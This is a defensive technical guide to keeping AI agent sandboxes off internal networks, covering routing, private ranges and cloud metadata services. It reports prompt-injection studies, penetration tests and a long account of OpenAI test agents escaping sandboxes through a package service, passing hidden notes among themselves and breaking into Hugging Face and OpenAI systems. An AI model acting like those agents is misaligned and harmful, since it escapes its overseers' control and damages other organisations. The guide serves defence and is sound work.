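# Keeping AI agent sandboxes out of internal networks: blocking internal addresses and management ports, and testing the block

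## How an agent sandbox is connected to a network

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request, such as a shell command. An ordinary program, called the runtime, carries out the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. A coding agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in one task, installing software and running programs that the model has just written.

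Few operators want an agent's code running directly on a laptop or a production server, so they run it in a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine set up for that code. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, other processes and network devices, but it shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the host machine. A virtual machine runs its own kernel. Both usually have a network connection, because agents download packages and read documentation. The host is usually on a private network with databases, build servers and administration pages. The operator needs to block the sandbox from reaching anything on that private network while keeping its internet connection.

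### Why the agent's code counts as untrusted

Coding agents "perform arbitrary code execution by design", according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Nobody can list in advance which programs will run. Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model like a user in operating system security, as an untrusted actor whose actions another component has to check. This doesn't require assuming that the model is malicious.

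One reason for distrust is that an agent may follow instructions planted in what it reads. A language model receives its instructions and its reading material in the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a sentence in a web page or bug report can work as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for it in about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or one in 3.3 million items. One was an ordinary-looking bug report whose hidden comment told the project's own agent to run a command that would have exposed an access token. When they replayed all 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them and the other four carried out none.

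Those numbers may understate the risk, because they describe attacks found in the wild rather than determined attempts against a particular agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a public contest in which people tried hard to attack 13 models, making 272,000 attempts. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even the lowest rate is a concern if the attacker can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

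Attackers can also get in through packages, because installing a Python package can run its author's code before anyone uses the package. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, planted bad instructions in the setup files of sample projects and asked nine combinations of model and agent software to set the projects up. The agents caught obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run, but almost all of the combinations installed from an untrusted package server when the files pointed to one. Models can also invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names that five recent models mentioned belonged to no existing package, so an attacker could register them. This seems to happen rarely (somebody registered about 1% of the invented names within six months), but at least 23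 names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

Sometimes an agent causes a breach with no outsider involved. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents in which Claude gained access to real companies' systems during security exercises, and attributed them partly to "recklessness" in pursuing the assigned task. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

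It is sensible to assume that any program might run in the sandbox, including one that an attacker wrote. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the manual for a system on which the research group METR tests AI models, describes the program that calls the model as trusted and the sandbox, which doesn't hold a key to the model, as untrusted.

### Addresses, ports, routes and names

Every machine on a network has at least one IP address, a number that other machines use to send it data. An address in IPv4, the older version, has 32 bits and is written as four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 172.17.0.2. An IPv6 address has 128 bits and looks like fd00::1. Many machines have both, so a block has to cover both. The blogger simedw warns in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* that IPv4 firewall rules don't affect IPv6 traffic.

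Slash notation describes a range of addresses. The number after the slash is how many leading bits stay fixed, so an IPv4 range ending in /n contains 2^(32−n) addresses. In 172.17.0.0/16, the first 16 bits (the first two numbers) are fixed and the other 16 are free, which gives 65,536 addresses, from 172.17.0.0 to 172.17.255.255. A /24 has 256 addresses and a /32 has one. The boundary can also fall in the middle of a number, as in 172.16.0.0/12, which runs from 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255. That range is one of a few private ranges, which any organisation may use inside its own network and which routers on the public internet do not forward traffic to. An organisation's systems can also have public addresses, so "internal address" here means any address that leads to them, private or not.

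The address identifies a machine, and the port, a number up to 65535, identifies a service on it. Web servers normally listen on port 443 for encrypted traffic, the PostgreSQL database on 5432, and SSH, a common tool for administering machines remotely, on 22.

A route specifies where a machine sends data next. Each machine keeps a table of routes that pairs address ranges with next stops, and when several ranges match a destination, the machine uses the narrowest. Almost every table also has a default route, 0.0.0.0/0, which matches every IPv4 address, so the machine uses it when no narrower range matches. The default route leads to a gateway, a machine that passes the data on towards other networks.

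Address translation lets many machines share one address. As data leaves, the gateway replaces the sender's address with its own and records the swap so it can send the reply to the right machine. On Linux this is often called masquerading.

To connect to a machine by name, such as example.com, a program asks a DNS server (DNS is the internet's directory of names) for the machine's address and then connects to that address. A program that already has the address can skip the lookup, so hiding a name does not protect the machine behind it. An exercise in *Bridge network driver*, a page in the manual for the container software Docker, shows this. One container tries to contact a second by name and gets the error "bad address", but it gets a reply when it tries the second container's IP address, 172.17.0.2.

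### Two connections out of one container

Suppose a process in a container tries to reach a database at 172.31.2.50, on the host's network, and then a public website at 203.0.113.10. Docker's documentation of the path uses 172.17.0.2 as the container's example address and 172.31.2.1 as the host's.

When Docker starts the container, it creates a network namespace, which is a separate set of network devices and routes. It then runs a virtual cable from the namespace to a bridge called docker0, a software switch on the host. The container gets an address from the bridge's range, 172.17.0.0/16, and a default route to the bridge's address, normally 172.17.0.1. *How Container Networking Works* builds the same arrangement by hand, using standard Linux tools instead of Docker, and simedw notes that the general pattern also applies to Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines.

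Now the process opens its connection to the database. The address 172.31.2.50 lies outside 172.17.0.0/16, so the only route that matches is the default one. The data crosses the virtual cable to docker0 and arrives in the host, which looks in its own routing table, finds that the database is on its local network, and selects its physical network card, eth0. Just before the data leaves, the host swaps the container's address for its own. The website connection goes like this:

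| Stage | To the database | To the website |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | 172.31.2.50, port 5432 | 203.0.113.10, port 443 |
| Route in the container | Default route, to 172.17.0.1 | Default route, to 172.17.0.1 |
| Way into the host | Virtual cable, then docker0 | Virtual cable, then docker0 |
| Route in the host | Directly to the database, through eth0 | To the network's router, through eth0 |
| Sender's address on leaving | 172.31.2.1 | 172.31.2.1 |

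The two paths are identical up to the host's routing table, where only the next stop differs. Routing finds a way to the destination without checking whether the sandbox should be allowed to go there. To keep the website reachable but block the database, someone has to add an egress control, a rule or device that limits which outgoing connections the sandbox may make. Docker allows outgoing connections by default. In the same manual page, a new container with no network settings of its own successfully contacts google.com.

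Because of address translation, outgoing connections from the sandbox carry the Docker host's address by default, according to Docker's *Port publishing and mapping*. The database therefore records 172.31.2.1 as the sender whether the connection came from the agent's code or from the host itself. If the database's firewall admits the host, it admits the sandbox too. The natural place to distinguish the sandbox's traffic is on the host, before its address is translated.

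Two other paths bypass eth0. By default, containers on the same bridge can connect to each other freely, so a sandbox that shares a bridge with a test database can reach it without any traffic leaving the host. simedw also points out that a container may reach services on the host by connecting to the bridge's address, 172.17.0.1 in this example. A rule that applies only to traffic leaving the host would not cover either path.

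### Isolating the machine does not isolate the network

Even if the container in this example were perfectly sealed in every other respect, with no view of the host's files or processes and no kernel flaw to exploit, the database connection would still go through, because it doesn't depend on any of those things. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, makes this argument for microVMs, the small virtual machines that many agent products use. A microVM can keep code away from the host and from other customers' code, but by itself it can't stop that code from probing internal services. Tuttle writes for Vercel, which sells sandboxes with a firewall included and so benefits from this conclusion, but the path of the data shows that it's correct.

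METR's manual treats network isolation and kernel isolation as separate settings. At its standard level, some sandboxes run as plain containers on the host's kernel, but a rule still blocks access to METR's internal infrastructure. A strong virtual machine with an open network is also possible. NVIDIA's red team also lists the two separately, calling network controls mandatory and a separate kernel "recommended".

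Docker's *Network policies*, a page from early 2026 that describes an older version of its sandboxes, calls the microVM the primary isolation and the network rules an additional layer. Network rules enforced by the host do depend on the microVM, because an attacker who breaks out of it and takes over the host can switch them off. But if the sandbox can already connect to an internal database, an attacker can reach that database without breaking out.

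### The four network policies

A sandbox's network access generally follows one of four policies:

| Policy | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Connections to any address that the host can reach, internal or public |
| Internet-only | Connections to public internet addresses, but not to internal ones |
| Allowlist | Connections to destinations on a list, and nothing else |
| No network | No outgoing connections at all |

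All four are in use. Vercel gives its sandboxes unrestricted internet access by default. Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* describes an internet-only default, which leaves the public internet open and blocks private address ranges, the cluster's name lookup and the metadata service (a local address where a cloud machine can get its settings and temporary credentials). A sample log on Docker's older page shows such a policy refusing a connection to 192.168.1.100 on port 22 and allowing one to the public registry of JavaScript packages on port 443. *Network Policy*, from Harbor, a framework for running agents on test tasks, lists the modes "public", "allowlist" and "no-network", with no separate name for internet-only.

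An agent can work in a sandbox with no network if the model and the runtime are outside it. In METR's system, the trusted program sends commands into the container and reads files out of it through a separate control channel that the network policy doesn't affect. Other operators, such as simedw, run the whole agent program inside the sandbox, so it needs a way to reach the model's provider. In that case, an allowlist with a single entry is about as strict as the policy can get.

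Vendors' names for these policies are a poor guide to what they permit. Google Cloud calls the network posture of its Agent Sandbox "Default Deny", although the public internet is open. An NVIDIA preset with "open-internet" in its name lets the sandbox connect to both public and private addresses on ports 80 and 443. Docker's older page used "allowlist mode" for a policy that allows everything except what the user blocks, which is the reverse of the usual meaning. The current presets in Docker's *Local policy* are "Open", "Balanced" and "Locked Down", and "Balanced" is an allowlist that already covers AI providers, package managers, code hosts and cloud services. An operator has to read the rules to know whether a sandbox can reach the database.

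## How a sandbox becomes a route into internal systems

If an agent's code can connect to an internal database, it may be able to reach other systems from there. The database might hold a password for the build server, and the build server might have permission to change what runs in production. Security teams call moving from one compromised system to others "lateral movement". A "pivot" is a machine that the attacker starts from or passes through.

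An attacker normally has to break into a machine on a private network before using it to attack other systems there. An operator who puts a sandbox on that network gives the attacker such a machine, because sandboxes are built to run unknown code. The possible harm depends on which services accept connections from the sandbox and what those services can reach.

### Why a place inside the network helps an attacker

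Many internal services accept or reject connections based on the caller's address. Someone setting up a database might let any machine in 172.31.2.0/24 connect without a password, since only the company's own machines have addresses in that range. This is reasonable as long as the company controls every program on those machines. But if one of the machines runs an agent's code in a sandbox, address translation makes the sandbox's connections look like the host's, so the database lets the sandbox connect without a password too.

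On a cloud machine, the metadata service at 169.254.169.254 gives programs temporary credentials, for example to read files from the company's cloud storage. Sandboxed code that can reach this address may get the same credentials as the host's own software. That can be worse than one open port, because the code can send the credentials to somebody outside, who can often use them from another computer until they expire. Blocking the metadata service afterwards doesn't cancel them.

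Administration interfaces give control over whole machines. SSH requires a key or password, but some administration pages accept anyone on the local subnet. Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines, has an interface, usually on port 6443, that lets an administrator start containers on any of them. Even if an interface requires a login, an open port lets code in the sandbox try stolen passwords or attack a flaw in the login software.

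Services that the agent is meant to use can also provide a route. A common one is a package mirror, an internal server that downloads public software packages and passes them on so that sandboxes don't have to contact the internet themselves. The mirror needs internet access, and many other machines install packages from it. Code that can misuse the mirror gains some of its internet access and some of its influence over those machines.

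### An example network

The host and the database from the earlier example can serve again, with a few machines added:

```
sandbox  172.17.0.2
   |
host  172.31.2.1 ------- metadata service  169.254.169.254
   |
   |   host's network, 172.31.2.0/24
   +--- database          172.31.2.50   port 5432
   +--- build server      172.31.2.60   port 8080
   +--- package mirror    172.31.2.70   port 443  ---> internet
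   |
firewall  (lets only the build server through)
   |
   |   production network, 172.31.9.0/24
   +--- web server        172.31.9.20   port 22
   +--- Kubernetes API    172.31.9.30   port 6443
```

The firewall admits only the build server to the production network, because the build server has to install new versions of the company's website there. The sandbox can't connect to any production machine directly. Its code can still get a long way:

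| First step | Why the connection is useful | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Accepts the host's address without a password | Any system whose password is stored in the database |
| Build server | Its administration page is open to the subnet | The web server and the Kubernetes API, through the firewall |
| Metadata service | Gives out the host's temporary credentials | Any cloud storage that the host may read |
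| Package mirror | The agent needs it to install software | The internet, and machines that install from the mirror |

The sandbox can reach the production web server in two connections, first to the build server and then from there to the web server. The firewall allows the second connection because it checks the sender's address, which is the build server's. A tester who tried to connect directly from the sandbox to the web server would see the connection fail, and might conclude that production was safe.

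Code that can reach a service can't necessarily control it. If the build server's page required a password, the code would need one before it could take the second step, and if the database held only test data, there would be little to steal. But the operator would have to get all these settings right, often on machines that other teams run, whereas blocking the first connection cuts off everything behind it. Here, blocking three addresses (the database, the build server and the metadata service) removes three of the four routes. The package mirror is harder to block because the agent can't do its work without it. A service of this kind was the weak point in the incident described next.

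### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's August technical report covers what happened on both companies' networks.

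OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, with tools such as a command line and Python, and controlled the container's network access separately. The agents had no direct internet connection and installed software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted inside its research network. OpenAI chose this design partly to keep sandboxes from contacting the outside directly.

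The trouble with Artifactory had started two months earlier, in a training run rather than a hacking test. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. By May 26, other agents had succeeded. They had also begun leaving each other notes in Artifactory, starting with a request for a missing file.

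On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep (an attempt to contact many ports or machines to see which respond) inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a "network pivot". The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. A port sweep may have looked like part of a hacking exercise, but by then the responders knew that the agents were using Artifactory as a pivot.

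The agents kept going until their activity brought Artifactory down late on July 4. OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. It resumed cybersecurity testing on July 7, and agents reached the internet again early on July 8.

On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls denied the attempt, so the agent went out through Artifactory instead, using a previously unknown flaw. Anyone testing the direct block that day could have seen the connection fail and concluded that the block was enough. According to OpenAI's analysis, blocking direct access was insufficient because shared services and private network links could provide "transitive paths", which are routes out through another system.

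Artifactory also linked sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An agent could post on the board with only the permissions it needed to install packages. Testing whether one sandbox could connect to another would have missed this channel, because each agent needed to contact only the package service.

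### From one Hugging Face worker to several clusters

After reaching the internet, the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. This machine had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster, according to a Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents got in through the service that processes datasets uploaded by users. They prepared datasets that made the service's workers, which are containers on Hugging Face's production machines, run the agents' commands.

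A worker like this has a lot in common with an agent sandbox. It handles material from strangers, and it sits on an internal network. The first command ran on a worker at 16:07 UTC on July 11. In under 13 hours, according to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in that one worker to administrative and machine-level access across several clusters. The report traces several paths:

| What the agents reached | Path from a compromised worker |
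|---|---|
| Temporary cloud credentials for the machine | The metadata service |
| Full control of a production machine | The worker's access to Kubernetes |
| A read-only administrator's view of a cluster | A stored credential for Hugging Face's cluster-access tool, which the worker's account could read |
| A new container in another connected cluster | Access associated with the worker |

The agents took longer to get the source code. Hugging Face protected its code repositories partly by network location, so a stolen login was not always enough. But the secrets the agents had found in the cluster included a key for the company's VPN, which lets remote machines join the internal network. Late on July 12 they used the key to join the Modal machine to the VPN, which gave it the same network location as a legitimate machine. They downloaded source code about two hours later.

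Some limits held. One agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials but could use them only to read information about that machine and its container, and Kubernetes refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. *Hugging Face Breach*, a summary by the security vendor SOC Prime, reports that restrictions on private links and addresses also kept the agents out of Hugging Face's main production database. They got into a smaller internal database, where they found five datasets that seemed related to their tests.

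An operator needs to block connections from the sandbox to internal services and also limit what credentials can do. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says exposed service credentials do "the heavy lifting" once the attacker can run code, and it recommends narrower permissions and credentials that expire sooner. This seems right about the later steps, but the agents collected some of those credentials by connecting to the metadata service and to Kubernetes from a worker that processed strangers' files. Blocking those connections would have left them with less to steal, and narrower permissions would have made what they stole less useful.

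### The movement inside OpenAI's own clusters

Agents also moved through OpenAI's internal systems, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. On July 19, agents escaped an Artifactory container and took full control of its host machine, which let them move into connected systems. In another run that day, agents using a different internal model regained administrator access to Artifactory with material that earlier agents had left in its cache. Cleaning up a compromised shared service therefore requires removing whatever the attacker stored there, as well as fixing the original vulnerability.

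The agents reached administrator level in OpenAI's managed Kubernetes service. They obtained tokens for the company's secret store, for its system for managing cloud permissions and for a platform for building software. They also read 956 secrets, including some credentials for security monitoring. They created public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. This may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to outsiders.

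An alert about unusual account activity came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach only on July 20, a week after the main intrusion. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. But the June 27 alert suggests that the problem wasn't only technical. The monitoring tool detected the port sweep that time, and people who knew that the agents had a pivot let them continue.

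### IBM's tests of two agent products

OpenAI was running hacking exercises with an unusually persistent model, but evidence from commercial products suggests that companies with ordinary coding assistants face this risk too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM Research conducted in 2025 on proprietary agent products. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

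One product was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. Its developers had restricted it to a list of approved commands, but the testers got around the list with instructions in a bug report and ran their own commands in the container. From there they could get a remote command line by connecting out to a server they controlled, and could also reach internal cloud storage that held copies of the code repositories using the assistant. Someone who could only report bugs in one project could therefore have reached other projects' data.

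The second product let users design chatbots and give them tools written in Python. This code ran in a Kubernetes container with no restrictions on outgoing connections. Inside the container, the testers found certificates, internal system information and settings that pointed to internal services. They judged that an attacker could use these for lateral movement, but they don't report doing so themselves, so this case is weaker evidence than the first. Files also persisted between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's data without making any network connection.

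The developers had relied on the security of cloud infrastructure that already hosted other applications. Its monitoring had the same flaw as the database, and didn't flag the malicious activity because the traffic came from trusted internal services. An operator who plans to leave internal connections open and catch misuse later should check whether the monitoring covers internal traffic.

Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. The testers also had access to the first product's code, although Eykholt and colleagues think a determined attacker could have managed without it. Still, the tests show that a network can be exposed without an exceptional model, because the agent only had to run a command and human attackers could carry out the remaining steps.

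### How well agents move through test networks

Since 2025, agents have become able to do much of that remaining work themselves. The clearest measurements come from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The network has about 20 machines on four subnets, and getting from the first foothold to control of the whole network takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, much like an agent in a badly isolated sandbox.

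In its first tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI recorded the first complete solution. A later version did better, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also gives a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, added Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and compared it with others. The scores below come from these three sources:

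| Model | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Complete solutions in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Not given | 6 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The averages matter as much as the complete solutions, because an agent that fails the test by stopping at step 17 might, on a real network, already have reached the database the operator cared about. An attacker could also afford many attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's earlier models and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2.

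The test network is easier than a well-run real one. It has no defenders, it does not penalize an agent for setting off alerts, and its designers built in a path to the end. UK AISI / CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself when somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. Some internal networks fit that description fairly well, especially if their owners have put most of their effort into the outer firewall.

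Newer models do better still. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on short network-attack tasks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident. On long scenarios, where an agent has to plan an operation and recover from its own failures, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Careful defence still seems to make a difference, since Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any task in the hardest group of a separate set built on real software and hardware.

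In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI also tested agents on a system that wasn't built as a target, a staging copy of its own research platform with the same defences as the real one but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's command line on a virtual machine, and their goals included reaching other researchers' data. One model found a chain of five steps to reach other users' workloads and data, using less than £150 worth of tokens. AISI's engineers had not known about the weakness and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

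This result eases some doubts about the simulated network, because the path was unintentional and the defences were real. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one picked up some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. The result covers only one platform, and the weakness was in how AISI had isolated its cloud environment, so a firewall rule alone might not have fixed it. But the starting point was a command line on a machine inside the organisation, which is what an agent sandbox provides.

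### Does it matter that the models had reduced safeguards?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, such as filters for dangerous requests and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI found that adding its production instructions and agent software could cut attempts to compromise surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. When OpenAI ran the reviewing model on records of the incident, it found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes its production safeguards would have prevented the incident.

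The agents had instructions to develop attacks, and some of their tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The 700 agents that joined the attack are therefore a poor guide to what a commercial coding assistant will do with an ordinary task, such as fixing a spreadsheet. Training can also make this behavior less likely. In tests built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted surrounding systems 56% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

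But these are OpenAI's own tests, done after the event, and Wijk and colleagues did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. A hundredfold reduction may also leave many attempts, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If half of all runs would otherwise attack something nearby, which is close to the 56% in the separate test, a hundredfold cut would leave one run in 200, or 100 attempts in 20,000 runs.

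The reply also covers only the model's part in the incident. OpenAI's safeguards might have stopped its agents from attacking Hugging Face, but they would not have changed what a Hugging Face worker could reach. A human attacker who got into the same worker would have found the same metadata service. The attackers in the IBM tests were human, and in the second test they could run Python directly, without going through the model, so the model's training could not stop them. Training also cannot stop a malicious package that runs its own code in a sandbox.

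Attackers can also choose a model without effective safeguards. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and AISI found that the safeguards on the ones it tested barely hindered its testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

Finally, some operators have to turn the safeguards off. OpenAI did so to measure its models' full capabilities, and UK AISI / CAISI did the same with the US models in their comparison. In such a test, the sandbox and its network rules have to contain the model even if it tries to get out, which is a reason to make the rules stricter before the run begins.

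## Deciding which addresses and ports to block

In the example network, blocking three addresses removed three of the sandbox's four routes to other systems. In a real network, the operator first has to find the addresses to block, and few organisations keep a complete list. Before writing any rules, it is worth listing every internal system that the sandbox could reach, because the operator can derive both the rules and the tests from that list.

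### Drawing up the inventory

The host's routing table is a good place to start. On Linux, `ip route` and `ip -6 route` print it. Every route except the default leads to a network that somebody connected, such as a VPN or a Docker bridge. The default route needs checking too, because the router it leads to may have its own private links. On a cloud network, the provider's console shows these links and every public address the company rents.

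Other records cover what the routes leave out. The internal DNS server lists named machines, and the settings of a Kubernetes cluster include the address ranges for its containers. The firewall settings of outside services, such as a hosted database, show whether those services accept connections from the company's public address.

Each entry should list the address or range, what is there, and whether the agent needs it. If the agent needs it, the entry should also give the port. If nobody knows what a range is for, it is safer to block it and see whether anyone complains.

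### The standard ranges

IANA, which keeps the internet's number registries, lists special-use address ranges in *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009) and *IPv6 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2006). Nine of these ranges belong on almost every sandbox's block list. The RFC numbers refer to the documents that define each range.

| Range | Addresses | Standard | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | RFC 1918 | Private networks |
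| 172.16.0.0/12 | 1,048,576 | RFC 1918 | Private networks, including Docker's usual bridge |
| 192.168.0.0/16 | 65,536 | RFC 1918 | Private networks, especially in homes and small offices |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | 4,194,304 | RFC 6598 | Shared space for internet providers, which some clouds and VPNs also use |
| 169.254.0.0/16 | 65,536 | RFC 3927 | Link-local addresses, including many metadata services |
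| 127.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | RFC 1122 | Loopback, meaning the machine itself |
| fc00::/7 | 2^121 | RFC 4193 | Unique local addresses, the IPv6 version of private ranges |
| fe80::/10 | 2^118 | RFC 4291 | IPv6 link-local addresses |
| ::1/128 | 1 | RFC 4291 | IPv6 loopback |

Link-local addresses work only between machines on the same link, and routers are not supposed to forward traffic to them.

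The range 100.64.0.0/10 is easy to forget because it isn't one of the three well-known private ranges. The default block list in Docker's older *Network policies* page includes the other eight ranges in the table but omits this one. Docker describes the list as blocking cloud metadata services, and it does on Amazon's cloud, but it misses Alibaba Cloud's metadata address, which *Instance metadata* lists as 100.100.100.200. METR's filtering proxy refuses all of 100.64.0.0/10, as well as 198.18.0.0/15, which is for network benchmarks, and everything from 224.0.0.0 upwards, which is for multicast or reserved.

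Inside a container with its own network namespace, the loopback address 127.0.0.1 refers to the container itself. Many ordinary programs use it to communicate with each other, so blocking it there would break them for no benefit. But if a proxy on the host makes connections for the sandbox, a request for 127.0.0.1 through that proxy connects to the host. The proxy's block list should therefore include the loopback ranges.

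### What the standard ranges miss

Some internal systems have public addresses. A staff dashboard might be on the open internet but accept connections only from the company's own public address. Sandbox traffic often leaves through that same address. In METR's system, for example, the whole deployment shares one public address. When the sandbox shares the company's address, the dashboard accepts connections from the agent's code because they come from a trusted source, as the database did in the earlier example. Besides blocking the dashboard's address, the operator can route sandbox traffic through a separate public address that no service trusts. This also helps protect services that the inventory missed.

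IPv6 makes the problem more common. A company can give its internal machines public IPv6 addresses and rely on a firewall to keep outsiders away. Alibaba Cloud's examples of private cloud networks include IPv6 ranges starting with 2408, which are outside fc00::/7. If an operator blocks only the ranges in the table, the sandbox could still reach these machines. On networks that translate between IPv6 and IPv4, addresses starting with 64:ff9b can contain an IPv4 address, so the operator should check whether the translator will connect to internal machines.

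Peering, which is a private link between two cloud networks, can expose systems that belong to another team or company. A VPN can likewise expose systems in an office. These networks usually use private address ranges, but they don't have to. Microsoft's *What is IP address 168.63.129.16?* says that customers of its Azure cloud can choose any address space for a private network. Some cloud services that normally have public addresses can also get private ones. METR's manual warns that when one such option is on, Amazon's container registry and secret store get addresses inside METR's main cloud network, so METR's sandboxes can't reach them directly.

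The sandbox's host may also have a public address. Blocking the private ranges covers the host's addresses on the bridge and the company's network, but not its public address.

Kubernetes clusters add two ranges, one for containers and one for services. A service address doesn't belong to a particular machine. When a program connects to one, software on the sender's machine replaces that address with the address of a container that provides the service. A firewall may check the destination before or after this change, so the inventory needs both ranges.

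Cloud providers also have special addresses of their own:

| Service | Address | Standard range that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata on Amazon's virtual machines | 169.254.169.254 and fd00:ec2::254 | Link-local and unique local |
| Credentials for containers in Amazon's Kubernetes service | 169.254.170.23 and fd00:ec2::23 | Link-local and unique local |
| Metadata for containers in Amazon's ECS service | 169.254.170.2 | Link-local |
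| Metadata on Alibaba Cloud | 100.100.100.200 | Shared address space |
| Azure's platform service | 168.63.129.16 | None |

Blocking 169.254.169.254, as many guides advise, would still leave the second and third services open. The second is a background program that runs on every machine in the cluster and listens on ports 80 and 2703, according to Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2025). Gruntwork describes the third as replacing the host's metadata service and giving each container its own permissions.

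Azure's platform service has a public IP address, so none of the standard ranges cover it. Microsoft also leaves it out of the downloadable files that list Azure's addresses. Virtual machines use the service to report that they are ready, look up names and get their own network addresses, so Microsoft recommends allowing its address in each machine's firewall. That advice applies to the host, so the operator can still block traffic to the address from the sandbox. The operator has to set this block on the host because Azure's network security groups don't apply to the service's ports 80 and 32526.

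### How a metadata service hands out credentials

On AWS, the credentials come from a role, which is a set of permissions that an administrator attaches to a virtual machine. A program on the machine requests the role's credentials from the metadata service and receives an access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. It uses the keys and token to sign requests to other AWS services. The program doesn't need a password, because the metadata service treats any request from the machine as legitimate.

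AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says that new credentials become available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, so code that can still reach the metadata service can keep renewing its access. Rancher's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns that containers can reach this service by default on the managed Kubernetes products of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DigitalOcean.

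The second version of Amazon's service, IMDSv2, requires a program to get a token with a PUT request and include it in later requests. Alibaba Cloud has a similar mode, but it is off by default. The token requirement protects against an attack in which an outsider tricks a web server into fetching an address the outsider chose, because the outsider usually can't make the server send a PUT request. But code in an agent sandbox can send any kind of request, so a token requirement alone doesn't stop it.

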